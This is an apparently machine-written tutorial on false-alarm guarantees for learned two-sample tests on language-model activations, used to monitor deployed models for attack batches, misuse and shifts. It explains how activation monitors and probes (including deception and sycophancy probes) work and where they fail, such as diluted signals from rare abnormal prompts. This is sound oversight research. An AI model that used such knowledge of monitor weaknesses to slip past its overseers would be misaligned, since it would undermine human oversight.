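# False-alarm guarantees for learned two-sample tests on AI model activations

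## What is a learned two-sample test, and why run one on a model's activations?

A two-sample test is a statistical check of whether two sets of data are likely to come from the same probability distribution. Biologists use these tests to compare gene measurements from healthy and cancerous tissue, and engineers use them to check whether the data reaching a deployed system still resembles the data it was built on. An engineer can also test an AI language model this way, by collecting the numbers it computes internally under conditions known to be normal, collecting them again in deployment, and raising an alarm if the two collections differ by more than chance would explain.

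In a learned two-sample test, the engineer fits a component such as a similarity measure, a set of features or a classifier to data instead of choosing it beforehand. Fitting usually makes the test more sensitive, but it can also break the guarantee that false alarms will occur no more often than a stated rate, which is what makes an alarm worth acting on.

### From a prompt to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up, which records each token's vector at one layer near the middle of the model. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, on these vectors to detect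 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed Google DeepMind's deployment of such probes in its Gemini models. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

Pooling reduces a prompt's token vectors to a single vector. It is needed because prompts differ in length, while most two-sample tests need every item to have the same shape. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which can carry information about the whole prompt because each position in these models draws on everything before it. Mean pooling averages the vectors, so a prompt with token vectors x₁ to xₙ becomes (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights from data.

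No pooling method is best for every task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For recognising high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data, the best mean-pooled probe reached 0.774 and the best last-token probe 0.687. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe came first at 0.879 and the mean-pooled probes came last. The order reversed because the replies in the sycophancy data followed a template and differed mainly in their closing words, so averaging diluted the signal. The best layer also varied by task, from 12 for deception to 19 for sycophancy and 20 for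 high stakes.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) also reports a higher mean AUROC over 20 domains for the last token (0.952) than for the average over all tokens (0.853). Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932. But *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which is closer to the monitoring problem, uses mean pooling at the final layer. The AUROC comparisons are for probes trained to find a known behaviour, so they are only a rough guide to which vector best reveals an unknown shift.

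Pooling limits what a test can detect. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of shift detection on image data, points out that whenever data is compressed, the inputs can change without changing the distribution of the compressed version. A test on the compressed data misses these changes. Choosing a layer and pooling rule in advance cannot by itself produce extra false alarms. But an engineer who tries ten layers and keeps the one where today's traffic looks most unusual can get extra false alarms, because the choice was learned from the data being tested.

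### What the comparison is for

The trusted activations form the reference sample, and those collected in deployment form the live batch. An attacker can spread an attack over many prompts that each look harmless, which is one reason to compare whole batches. For this reason, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing batches of hidden states against an attack-free reference.

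The model itself may also have changed. *Hopscotch* (2025) removes some attention blocks (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) to save computation, and measures the damage by comparing the hidden states of the original and altered models. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the discrepancy was 0.26 when the blocks were simply removed and 0.11 after a rescaling step meant to repair the damage. At a much smaller scale, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the token vectors of a prompt with those of the response to look for hallucinations.

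An alarm from any of these comparisons indicates only that the distributions differ. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts are benign. For example, a new school term or a popular new app could change the prompts a model receives without anyone misusing the model. An alarm caused by such a shift is unwelcome, but it is not false in the statistical sense used here, because the distribution did change.

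### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis is that the live batch and the reference sample have the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the standard procedure. The analyst fixes a level α, say 0.05, then reduces the two samples to a single number, the test statistic, which tends to be large when the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below α, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the monitor raises an alarm.

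A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm raised when the null hypothesis is true, and a test's level is an upper bound on the probability of one. The bound has to hold for every distribution the data might have, since nobody knows the distribution of a model's activations. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) include this requirement in their definition by taking the worst case over all distributions, and they prove the bound at every finite sample size. Power is the probability of an alarm when a real difference exists. Unlike the level, it varies with the kind of difference.

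Most of the guarantees below assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the data leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. If the reference and live activations are exchangeable, the labels "reference" and "live" are arbitrary, so an analyst can shuffle them to see how the test statistic varies by chance. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, doubts that deployed systems satisfy this assumption, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model.

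### Maximum mean discrepancy, by hand

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the statistic that much of this literature builds on, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two data points are. With x and x′ standing for points in the reference sample and y and y′ for points in the live batch, the squared MMD is

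MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the points are as similar across the samples as within them, the terms cancel. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

Suppose the reference sample is {0, 1} and the live batch is {3, 4}. Define the similarity between two numbers with the Laplace kernel k(a, b) = 2^(−|a−b|), which is 1 for identical numbers and halves with each unit of distance. Within the reference sample, the four ordered pairs have similarities 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which average 3/4. The live batch has the same average. Across the samples, the distances are 3, 4, 2 and 3, so the similarities are 1/8, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/8, which average 9/64. Therefore MMD² = 3/4 + 3/4 − 2 × 9/64 = 39/32, or about 1.22. This estimate is biased upwards because it includes each point's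 similarity to itself. Leaving those pairs out gives the unbiased estimate, 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 9/64 = 23/32, or about 0.72.

We can judge whether 1.22 is large by comparing it with the values from every way of labelling the four numbers. Under exchangeability, any two of them were equally likely to be the live batch. Of the six possible choices, two give 1.22, two give 0.53 and two give 0.47. So 1.22 is the largest possible value, but two of the six choices give it, which makes the p-value 1/3. With two points in each sample, this test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level, however far apart the samples are.

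The MMD also has a more visual description. The witness function is the function whose average differs most between the two samples, within the class of smooth functions that the kernel defines. Up to a scaling factor, its value at a point t is

f(t) = average k(x, t) − average k(y, t).

In the example, f equals 21/32 at 0, 18/32 at 1, −18/32 at 3 and −21/32 at 4. Its average is 39/64 on the reference sample and −39/64 on the live batch. The gap between those averages is 39/32, which equals the squared MMD found above. Points where f is strongly negative are most typical of the live batch, so an investigator can use the witness to decide which prompts to read first. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) shows that ranking points this way gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how much each contributes to the overall discrepancy.

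If a fraction ε of the live traffic is abnormal and the rest matches the reference, the witness is proportional to ε and the squared MMD is proportional to ε². At 1% contamination, the squared MMD is therefore one ten-thousandth of what a wholly abnormal batch would give. This is a major reason to learn a kernel. Irrelevant features add noise to an already faint signal, so similarity should depend on the features that separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

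Even with a fixed kernel, the witness is computed from the same data that is then tested. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ordinary MMD test remains valid because the analyst finds the null distribution by shuffling, and each shuffle produces its own witness. Reusing data is therefore acceptable as long as the null distribution accounts for all of the fitting. If the analyst tunes the kernel on the labelled data and then holds it fixed while shuffling, the null distribution leaves out the tuning.

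### Using a classifier as the test

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell the two samples apart. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Oquab studied, the analyst labels every reference point 0 and every live point 1, shuffles the combined data, and splits it into a training part and a held-out part. The analyst then trains a classifier on the training part to predict the labels and uses its accuracy on the held-out part as the test statistic. If the two distributions are the same, each held-out guess has a 1/2 chance of being correct, and the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. With 100 held-out activations, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 59 or more correct guesses, which happens by chance about 4.4% of the time. A threshold of 58 would be too low, because 58 or more correct guesses happen by chance about 6.7% of the time.

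One experiment compared samples of papers from a machine learning conference. When both samples contained papers on Bayesian methods, a test based on a small neural network raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. When one sample contained deep learning papers instead, that test detected the difference in every trial, while a standard MMD test detected it in 91%.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) compared a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy with the best possible test, for two Gaussian distributions that can differ only in their means. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, they found that the classifier test is worse by at most a constant factor. Classifier tests and learned-kernel tests are closely related. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) treats classifier tests as essentially a special case of the kernel framework, and *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric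 Two-Sample Tests* (2020) trains a neural network to supply the kernel. The false-alarm problem is much the same for both kinds of test.

### Batch, prompt or stream

People use "monitoring" for three different jobs, and a false-alarm rate means something different in each because the unit of alarm, the item for which one false alarm is counted, is different. Rabanser and colleagues separate the jobs by the data available, assigning two-sample tests to a batch, anomaly detection to a single example, and change-point detection to a stream.

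The level limits the chance of a false alarm on each batch. A team that tests one batch a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing ever changes.

The monitor scores each prompt and compares the score with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of errors on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false positives from benign traffic. This gives a measured error rate, but not a guarantee about future prompts. A guarantee requires benign data held out to set the threshold, called a calibration set, and an argument that new benign prompts are exchangeable with that data. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per prompt means 10,000 false alarms for every million benign prompts.

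For a stream, the monitor updates a running statistic after each interaction and stops when the statistic first crosses a threshold, which Xie defines as the alarm time. A fixed 5% significance level is poorly suited to this because a monitor that repeats an ordinary test indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. False alarms are usually measured by the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

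### Four ways to train the detector

Whether a learned test stays within its stated false-alarm rate depends on how the data used to build the detector relates to the data being tested. The methods in use fall into four training regimes.

1. Separate data. The engineer fits the detector on data that plays no part in the test. Rabanser and colleagues did this when they trained an ordinary image classifier on the original training set and later compared its outputs on fresh reference and live samples.

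2. Part of the data. The engineer divides both samples, fits on one portion and tests on the other. The classifier test described above works this way.

3. Pooled data with the labels hidden. The engineer fits on all the points without knowing which are live. A common example is to set a kernel's width to the median distance between points in the combined sample.

4. The full labelled data. The engineer fits the detector to separate the live batch from the reference sample and then tests on those same points. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, train a detector between a suspect sample and an anomaly-free reference. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, tune a kernel on the full sample and adjust the alarm threshold to compensate.

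Training on all the labelled data is attractive because a live batch may contain only a few abnormal prompts, and setting half of them aside for training weakens the test. But this is also where the false-alarm guarantee is most likely to fail. According to *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, choosing the kernel on the tested data without correction causes the test to reject a true null hypothesis "far too often". Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, describe the same problem in time series, where analysts use the data to locate a change and then run a standard test on the segments either side of it.

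The central question is in which of these regimes the false-alarm rate stays at or below the promised 5%, and what must be true of the activations for that to hold.

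## Why does testing on the training activations raise false alarms?

The false-alarm guarantee fails most clearly when an engineer trains a detector to separate the live batch from the reference sample and then tests it on the same activations. Even when both samples come from one distribution, their averages differ a little by chance in almost every direction, and in some directions more than in others. Training picks the direction, kernel or classifier that shows the largest difference, so the test statistic is a maximum over everything the training could have picked. The usual threshold is calibrated to give 5% false alarms for a direction the engineer fixed before seeing the data, and the maximum exceeds it far more often than that.

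### A worked example in ten dimensions

Suppose the reference sample and the live batch each contain n activations with d coordinates, and all the coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the null hypothesis is true. Let D be the difference between the two sample means. The mean of n standard normal values has variance 1/n, so each coordinate of D has variance 2/n.

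An engineer who fixes a direction in advance, as a vector u of length 1, measures the difference along it as u·D. This also has variance 2/n, so the squared standardised difference is

n(u·D)²/2.

It follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases, so 3.84 is the usual cutoff.

Now suppose the engineer learns the direction from the same data. The sample means differ most along D itself, and the difference in that direction is the length of D. The squared standardised difference becomes

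n‖D‖²/2 = n(D₁² + … + D_d²)/2,

which is a sum of d squared standard normal variables. It follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and its average is d instead of 1. With ten dimensions, it exceeds 3.84 about 95% of the time.

| Dimensions (d) | False-alarm rate at a cutoff of 3.84 | Cutoff that gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.84 |
| 2 | 15% | 5.99 |
| 4 | 43% | 9.49 |
| 6 | 70% | 12.59 |
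| 10 | 95% | 18.31 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 31.41 |

Collecting more data does not lower these false-alarm rates, because they do not depend on n. Larger samples shrink the chance difference between the means, but they shrink its standard error by the same factor. Correlation between coordinates does not lower the rates either. If the covariance is known and the engineer picks the direction with the largest standardised difference, the square of that difference still follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

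The learned statistic is usable with the right cutoff, which is 18.31 in ten dimensions, but a real difference then has to be larger to raise an alarm. Finding this cutoff requires knowing the distribution of the maximum, and there is no formula for that distribution when the statistic is a neural network trained by gradient descent.

Activations have far more than ten coordinates. With d = 4,096 coordinates, the squared standardised difference averages 4,096, so the two means typically lie about 64 standard errors apart along the learned direction even though nothing has changed. With 1,000 activations per sample, a simple classifier that assigns each activation to the nearer sample mean will label about 92% of its training points correctly, but 50% of new ones.

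### Choosing the best layer

An engineer can cause the same problem without training anything, by running several ordinary tests and acting on the most extreme result. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the engineer runs a valid 5% test on each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

Kübler and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on kernel tests without data splitting, trace the error to using an unconditional probability where a conditional one is needed. The overall false-alarm rate depends on how often each test raises an alarm *given that the engineer selected it*, but the ordinary threshold limits how often it does so over all batches. Each of the 32 layers raises a false alarm on 5% of all batches, but on 81% of the batches where it is the most extreme layer.

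Sweeping the layers is normal practice. Bajwa and Poesio swept all 32 layers of their model to decide where to place each probe, but they used only training data, so the choice could not bias their evaluation. A monitor that chooses its layer using the live batch can bias its test.

Neighbouring layers compute similar vectors, so their tests tend to agree, and the actual false-alarm rate should be lower than 81%. In several studies of real models, researchers measured how high a score chance alone can still produce. They shuffled the labels, which removes any true relationship, and recorded the best score they could find.

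In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction that separates true from false sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Vicidomini used 45 pairs of sentences and scored each of 29 layers on held-out pairs. When the "true" and "false" labels were randomly swapped within pairs, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and reached 0.664 or more in 5% of the shuffles. The real labels gave 0.938, so chance is unlikely to explain that result. A score of 0.65 would have been weak evidence, despite being well above 0.5, because at least 5% of the shuffles scored that high.

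The right comparison also depends on the dataset. On a harder set of 250 pairs, the real score was only 0.638, but none of that set's 200 shuffles scored that high.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar gap for probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. Probes retrained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 across layers, but the highest-scoring layer reached 0.622 by chance.

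The search can be much wider than a set of layers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads (small components within the layers) in Mistral-7B for ones where the distances between demographic groups match the differences in those groups' survey answers. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the demographic attributes. For race combined with religion, the best head on the real data had a correlation of 0.45. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32.

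Other results suggest a smaller effect. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes 12 layers per model and finds that choosing the best layer on the evaluation data raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019 compared with choosing it on separate data. But the models in that study contain the information being probed for, so the layer that scored highest tended to be more informative than the others. Under the null hypothesis no layer is informative, and which layer scores highest is due to chance alone.

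A small rise in the score can also greatly increase false alarms. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes probes trained on random labels in three vision-language models, with 1,000 examples and held-out scoring. No layer of any model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.53, only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Yet if we treat the 1,000 predictions as independent guesses, a 5% test would raise an alarm at about 0.526. A larger sample brings both the highest score expected by luck and the alarm threshold closer to 0.5.

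### When a classifier can fit any labels

In high dimensions, the result of testing a classifier on its own training data may carry no information. If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the "reference" points from the "live" points however we label them. This is not always possible with four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

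The same holds in higher dimensions. A linear classifier on 4,096-dimensional activations, as in Mistral-7B, has 4,096 weights and one offset, or 4,097 adjustable numbers. Requiring an output of +1 for every live point and −1 for every reference point gives one linear equation per point. With 4,097 points in general position, meaning that no point is redundant as a third point on a line would be, these equations have a solution for every possible labelling. The classifier can therefore perfectly separate any live batch from any reference sample if they contain at most 4,097 activations in total. Even with 8,194 points, it can fit half of all possible labellings perfectly.

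Real studies often have far fewer points than this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 labelled prompts, and notes that the probe would fit its training data perfectly whether or not there was any signal. The researchers therefore scored it only on held-out prompts and penalized large weights.

A penalty or a smaller classifier reduces overfitting, but testing the training score can still raise false alarms. Brain imaging offers an example, since it also involves many features and few examples. In *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 100 healthy people into two equal groups and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. With 20 features per person, the final classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the people it had trained on and 49% on held-out people. In another version, they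 first compressed each person's data to a single number, which left the classifier little freedom to overfit. Its accuracy on the people it had trained on still averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points.

Suppose an analyst took the cutoff for 100 held-out examples, which is 59 correct guesses, and applied it to the training scores from the single-number version. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, about four in five of the random divisions would raise a false alarm.

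### Shuffling the labels with a frozen kernel

A permutation test does not prevent these false alarms if the engineer trains a kernel on the real labels and keeps it fixed while shuffling them. The test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the real labelling gives an unusually large statistic, so it needs no formula for the null distribution.

In a valid permutation test, the real labelling's statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled statistics when the null hypothesis is true. This no longer holds when a frozen kernel is tested on the activations it was trained on. The engineer chose the kernel to make the two samples look different under the real labelling and did not retrain it for each shuffled labelling, so the real statistic tends to rank high even when the null hypothesis is true.

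In the ten-dimensional example, suppose the engineer freezes the learned direction and then shuffles the labels. If n is much larger than d, the shuffled differences behave as they would along any fixed direction. Their squared standardised values follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so about 5% of them exceed 3.84. The value for the real labelling still follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Shuffling therefore gives the same wrong cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is again about 95%.

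A classifier that can fit any labels raises a false alarm on practically every unchanged batch if it is scored on its training activations and kept frozen while the labels are shuffled. Suppose it has 8,192 inputs and trains on 100 activations, half of them live. It labels all 100 correctly, but after a shuffle it agrees with only about half of the new labels. With 200 shuffles, the p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005, for practically every batch, whether or not anything has changed. If the engineer instead retrains the classifier after each shuffle, it fits every labelling perfectly and the p-value is always 1, so the test raises no false alarms but cannot detect a change either. *From Behavior to Mechanism* avoids both problems by rerunning the whole procedure, including held-out scoring, for each of 200 shuffles per layer.

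Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues ran both versions on data from 246 people, half of whom carried a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. In one version, they refitted the features after every shuffle. In the other, they fitted the features once, using the real labels, and refitted only the final classifier. They measured accuracy on the training data in both versions.

| | Features refitted for each shuffle | Features frozen |
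|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real labels | 0.630 | 0.655 |
| Average accuracy with shuffled labels | 0.564 | 0.518 |
| Gap, in standard deviations of the shuffled results | 2.9 | 6.3 |

Freezing the features more than doubled the apparent strength of the evidence. Some of the change may come from randomness in training the network, since the accuracy with real labels also changed, but the argument predicts the drop for the shuffled labels. In a separate check on healthy people, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues found that freezing did not raise the false-positive rate. But they compressed the data there with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, so the result is weak evidence about frozen features that were fitted to the labels.

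Holding a kernel fixed while shuffling is valid if the kernel was learned from data not used in the test. For this reason, *DUAL* (2025), which learns several kernels at once, trains them on one part of the sample and tests on the rest.

### Reusing the data in practice

Kübler and colleagues tested a naive method that uses all the data to choose a weighted combination of kernels, computes the statistic on the same data, and compares it with the threshold for a combination fixed in advance, with no correction for the reuse. They used a fast estimate of the MMD that averages over separate groups of four points, because its distribution is close to normal in large samples.

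To measure false alarms, they drew both samples from the same distribution, in three settings: a one-dimensional normal distribution, small images of handwritten digits, and a two-dimensional mixture of normal clusters. They aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate. For each type of data they tried three sets of kernels:

- one Gaussian kernel, which leaves nothing to choose
- a Gaussian kernel and a linear kernel
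- five Gaussian kernels of different widths and a linear kernel

The methods that split the data kept false alarms to the 5% level, as did the corrected tests that reused the data. The naive method exceeded that level, which Kübler and colleagues attribute to overfitting during training. They plot its false-alarm rates but don't state the values. As a rough guide, if the kernels' statistics were normal and uncorrelated, the naive method would raise false alarms about 11% of the time with two kernels and 43% with six. The actual rates may differ because the kernels in the experiment overlap.

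Six adjustable weights are far fewer than the thousands in a linear probe, let alone the number in a neural network. The thesis *Learning and Testing Powerful Hypotheses* (2023), which covers the same work, cautions that the correction needs strong assumptions and that adjusting for the selection may be impossible in more general settings.

Reusing the training data without correction can also make a bad method look like the most sensitive one. In another experiment, Kübler and colleagues built two distributions that differ in a way that only one of their five polynomial kernels can detect. When they left that kernel out and used up to three of the others, the valid tests raised alarms in 5% of trials, the same rate as for identical distributions. The naive method raised more alarms, and someone comparing the methods only on distributions known to differ would count the extra ones as successful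 detections.

Kübler and colleagues suggest checking a test's false-alarm rate by merging the two samples, splitting them again at random, running the test, and repeating. If the test uses a learned detector, the engineer has to retrain it in every repetition. If the engineer trains the detector once and only re-splits the data, the check will give a rate near 5% even for the ten-dimensional test that raises false alarms 95% of the time.

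## What does sample splitting guarantee, and what does it cost?

Sample splitting trains the detector on a random part of both the reference sample and the live batch, then tests it on the rest. This keeps false alarms at the stated rate for any detector, from a single direction to a deep network, without correcting the alarm threshold. The main drawback is that fewer samples are left for the test.

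### Why the guarantee holds

Call the training part T and the held-out part H, and let k(T) be the kernel that training produces from T. Suppose the engineer uses a test whose false-alarm rate is at most α for any kernel fixed in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and H is independent of T, then for every possible training part

P(alarm | T) ≤ α.

Once T is known, k(T) is just one particular kernel, and knowing T does not change the distribution of H. Averaging over all the training parts that could have occurred gives

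P(alarm) = average of P(alarm | T) ≤ α.

This argument holds however the engineer trained the kernel. A kernel that overfits or comes from buggy training code may detect nothing, but it cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α. In the ten-dimensional example, a direction learned from one half of the data behaves on the other half like one chosen beforehand, so the squared standardised difference exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases instead of 95%.

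The argument requires a test that is valid for a fixed kernel at the held-out sample size. A permutation test is valid at any sample size, while a threshold from a large-sample formula is only approximately valid. H must also be independent of T, although a permutation test requires only that the held-out reference and live activations be exchangeable given T.

### A deep kernel trained for power

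In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use a split to train a neural network that supplies the kernel. Their motivation is that a Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere. They illustrate this with two distributions that each form nine clusters in the same nine places, where eight of the clusters differ in shape. A Gaussian kernel needs many points to reveal the difference, because it treats all directions alike, while the direction in which a cluster is longest varies from one cluster to the next. Their kernel is

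k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

The network φ turns each input into a vector of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. The factor q keeps the similarity between very distant inputs low, whatever features the network learns. The number ε, between 0 and 1, ensures that the MMD is zero only for identical distributions, even if the network learns nothing useful.

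Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise power, which is not the same as maximising the MMD. A kernel can show a large average difference and still make a weak test if the estimate of that difference varies a lot between samples. With n points in each sample, the power is approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, σ/√n is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ, and r is the alarm threshold for n times that estimate. As n grows, r settles to a constant, so the first term grows and the second shrinks. For reasonably large samples, the best kernel is therefore the one with the largest ratio MMD²/σ.

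The whole test runs as follows:

1. Split the reference sample and the live batch into training and held-out parts.
2. Estimate MMD² and σ on the training part, adjust the network and kernel widths to increase their ratio, and repeat.
3. Freeze the kernel and compute the MMD estimate on the held-out part.
4. Shuffle the held-out labels many times, recompute the estimate with the frozen kernel, and take as the p-value the fraction of shuffles that give at least the real value.

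Freezing the kernel is safe here because the held-out labels had no influence on it. However, the published algorithm does not count the real labelling among the shuffles, so the p-value can be exactly 0. With 100 shuffles, this happens on about 1% of unchanged batches, which is too often for a monitor with a level of 0.1%. Adding 1 to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value fixes this.

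In one experiment, Liu and colleagues compared particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with those that do not, using four measurements that carry little information about the difference. In another, they compared real handwritten digits with digits from an image generator. The table compares some of the results at the 5% level with the power of a test based on a neural classifier's accuracy.

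| Data | Points per held-out sample | False-alarm rate, deep kernel | Power, deep kernel | Power, classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1,000 | 3.7% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Collisions | 3,000 | 6.9% | 40.3% | 25.7% |
| Collisions | 5,000 | 6.2% | 69.9% | 59.2% |
| Collisions | 10,000 | 4.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Digits | 200 | 5.6% | 55.5% | 19.3% |
| Digits | 400 | 5.6% | 99.6% | 64.6% |
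| Digits | 1,000 | 6.2% | 100% | 100% |

Each rate comes from at least 1,000 tests, run by training ten kernels and testing each on 100 samples. With 1,000 independent tests, an exact 5% test would usually give a false-alarm rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. All the false-alarm rates in the table fall in that range except the 6.9%, which is slightly above it.

The deep kernel has an advantage partly because training fixes only its features, and the test then computes a new witness function from the held-out data, whereas a classifier test fixes its whole decision rule during training. The training objective also matters. Over four datasets, a deep kernel's average power was 0.60 with features from a network trained as a classifier, and 0.76 when the network was trained for power.

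The method needs more data than these sample sizes, which cover only the held-out samples. The training samples were just as large, and Liu and colleagues used a validation set of the same size to choose settings such as the learning rate. Reaching 99.6% power on the digits therefore took 800 images from each source, or 1,200 with the validation set.

The same kind of test can be nearly useless with small live batches. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, ran the deep-kernel test at the 10% level with 10, 20 or 50 deployment samples. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it detected the shift in 9%, 12% and 27% of trials. On tissue images from different hospitals, it reached 42%, 62% and 69%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer image collection that imitates the CIFAR-10 benchmark, detection was 24% with 10 images and 5%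 with 50, below the permitted false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues detected the difference between the same two collections in 74% of trials at the stricter 5% level, but they trained on 1,000 images from each and tested on 1,031.

### Features trained on other data

An engineer can avoid training on live data by learning the features from another dataset. In *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020) train a network on a separate, related dataset, pass both samples through it, and compare their average vectors at the last hidden layer. The conditional argument applies with the other dataset as T, so the whole live batch can be used for testing.

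They tried this on photographs and brain scans. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to tell Boeing 737s from Boeing 747s, and a network trained on 118 other dog breeds to tell Irish wolfhounds from Scottish deerhounds. They also applied a network trained on brain scans from one project to scans from another, and the test found a difference between 490 cognitively normal people and 314 people with Alzheimer's disease (p ≈ 0.0001).

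Kirchler and colleagues give two versions of the test. One sets its threshold with a large-sample formula, so its false-alarm guarantee is only approximate. The other shuffles the labels, which takes little compute because the network processes each item only once.

The test's power depends on whether the borrowed features respond to the change. Kirchler and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any difference if the auxiliary distributions are close enough to the tested ones, but nobody can check this in advance. On the dog photographs, features from a network trained to name breeds did much better than those from one trained only to compress and reconstruct the images. Kirchler and colleagues call splitting "the safe way to go" when data are plentiful.

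A language model's activations are already features of this kind, because the model learned them before the live batch existed. A test with a fixed kernel on raw activations, or on the output of an existing misuse probe, therefore needs no live data for training. But a probe for cyberattack requests may barely respond to a new kind of fraud, whereas a detector trained on half of the live batch might detect it.

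### How much data to hold out

The leading term in the power formula grows with the square root of the number of held-out points, so if the kernel is equally good, giving half the data to training has the same effect on power as halving the batch.

The loss is worse when abnormal prompts are rare. Suppose 4 of 200 live prompts are part of an attack and the engineer randomly splits the batch in half. There is a 6% chance that all four land in the training half, leaving none to detect, and the same chance that they all land in the held-out half, leaving none to train on. The most likely outcome is an even split, with two examples for training and two to detect.

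A larger training part gives a better kernel, but a weaker test of it. If the training part is too small, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* points out, the estimate of the power ratio is poor and the kernel overfits. Liu and colleagues derived a split that maximises a lower bound on power. With N points to divide, the number to train on is approximately

(c · N · √(log N))^(3/4).

If c were 1, this would mean training on 37% of 1,000 points, 23% of 10,000 and 14% of 100,000. The training share falls because a good kernel eventually improves little with more data, while extra test points continue to help. But c depends on the family of kernels and on how detectable the shift is, and the engineer knows neither well enough to calculate it. A fainter shift makes c larger, which increases the training data needed. With c = 10, the formula would give about 2,060 training points when only 1,000 points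 are available, so it is unusable at that size.

Experiments offer only a rough guide to choosing the split ratio. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) studies a related problem in which the training part is used to estimate a ratio of two densities instead of a kernel. It compares training shares of 20%, 50% and 80% on samples of 200 to 2,000 points. The 80% share reduced power, most visibly for two MMD-based tests on small samples, while the power of another test hardly changed. Kübler and colleagues found that their corrected test, which reuses all the data, had more power than splitting at every ratio they tried. An even split is a reasonable default, but no ratio is best in general.

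### When different splits disagree

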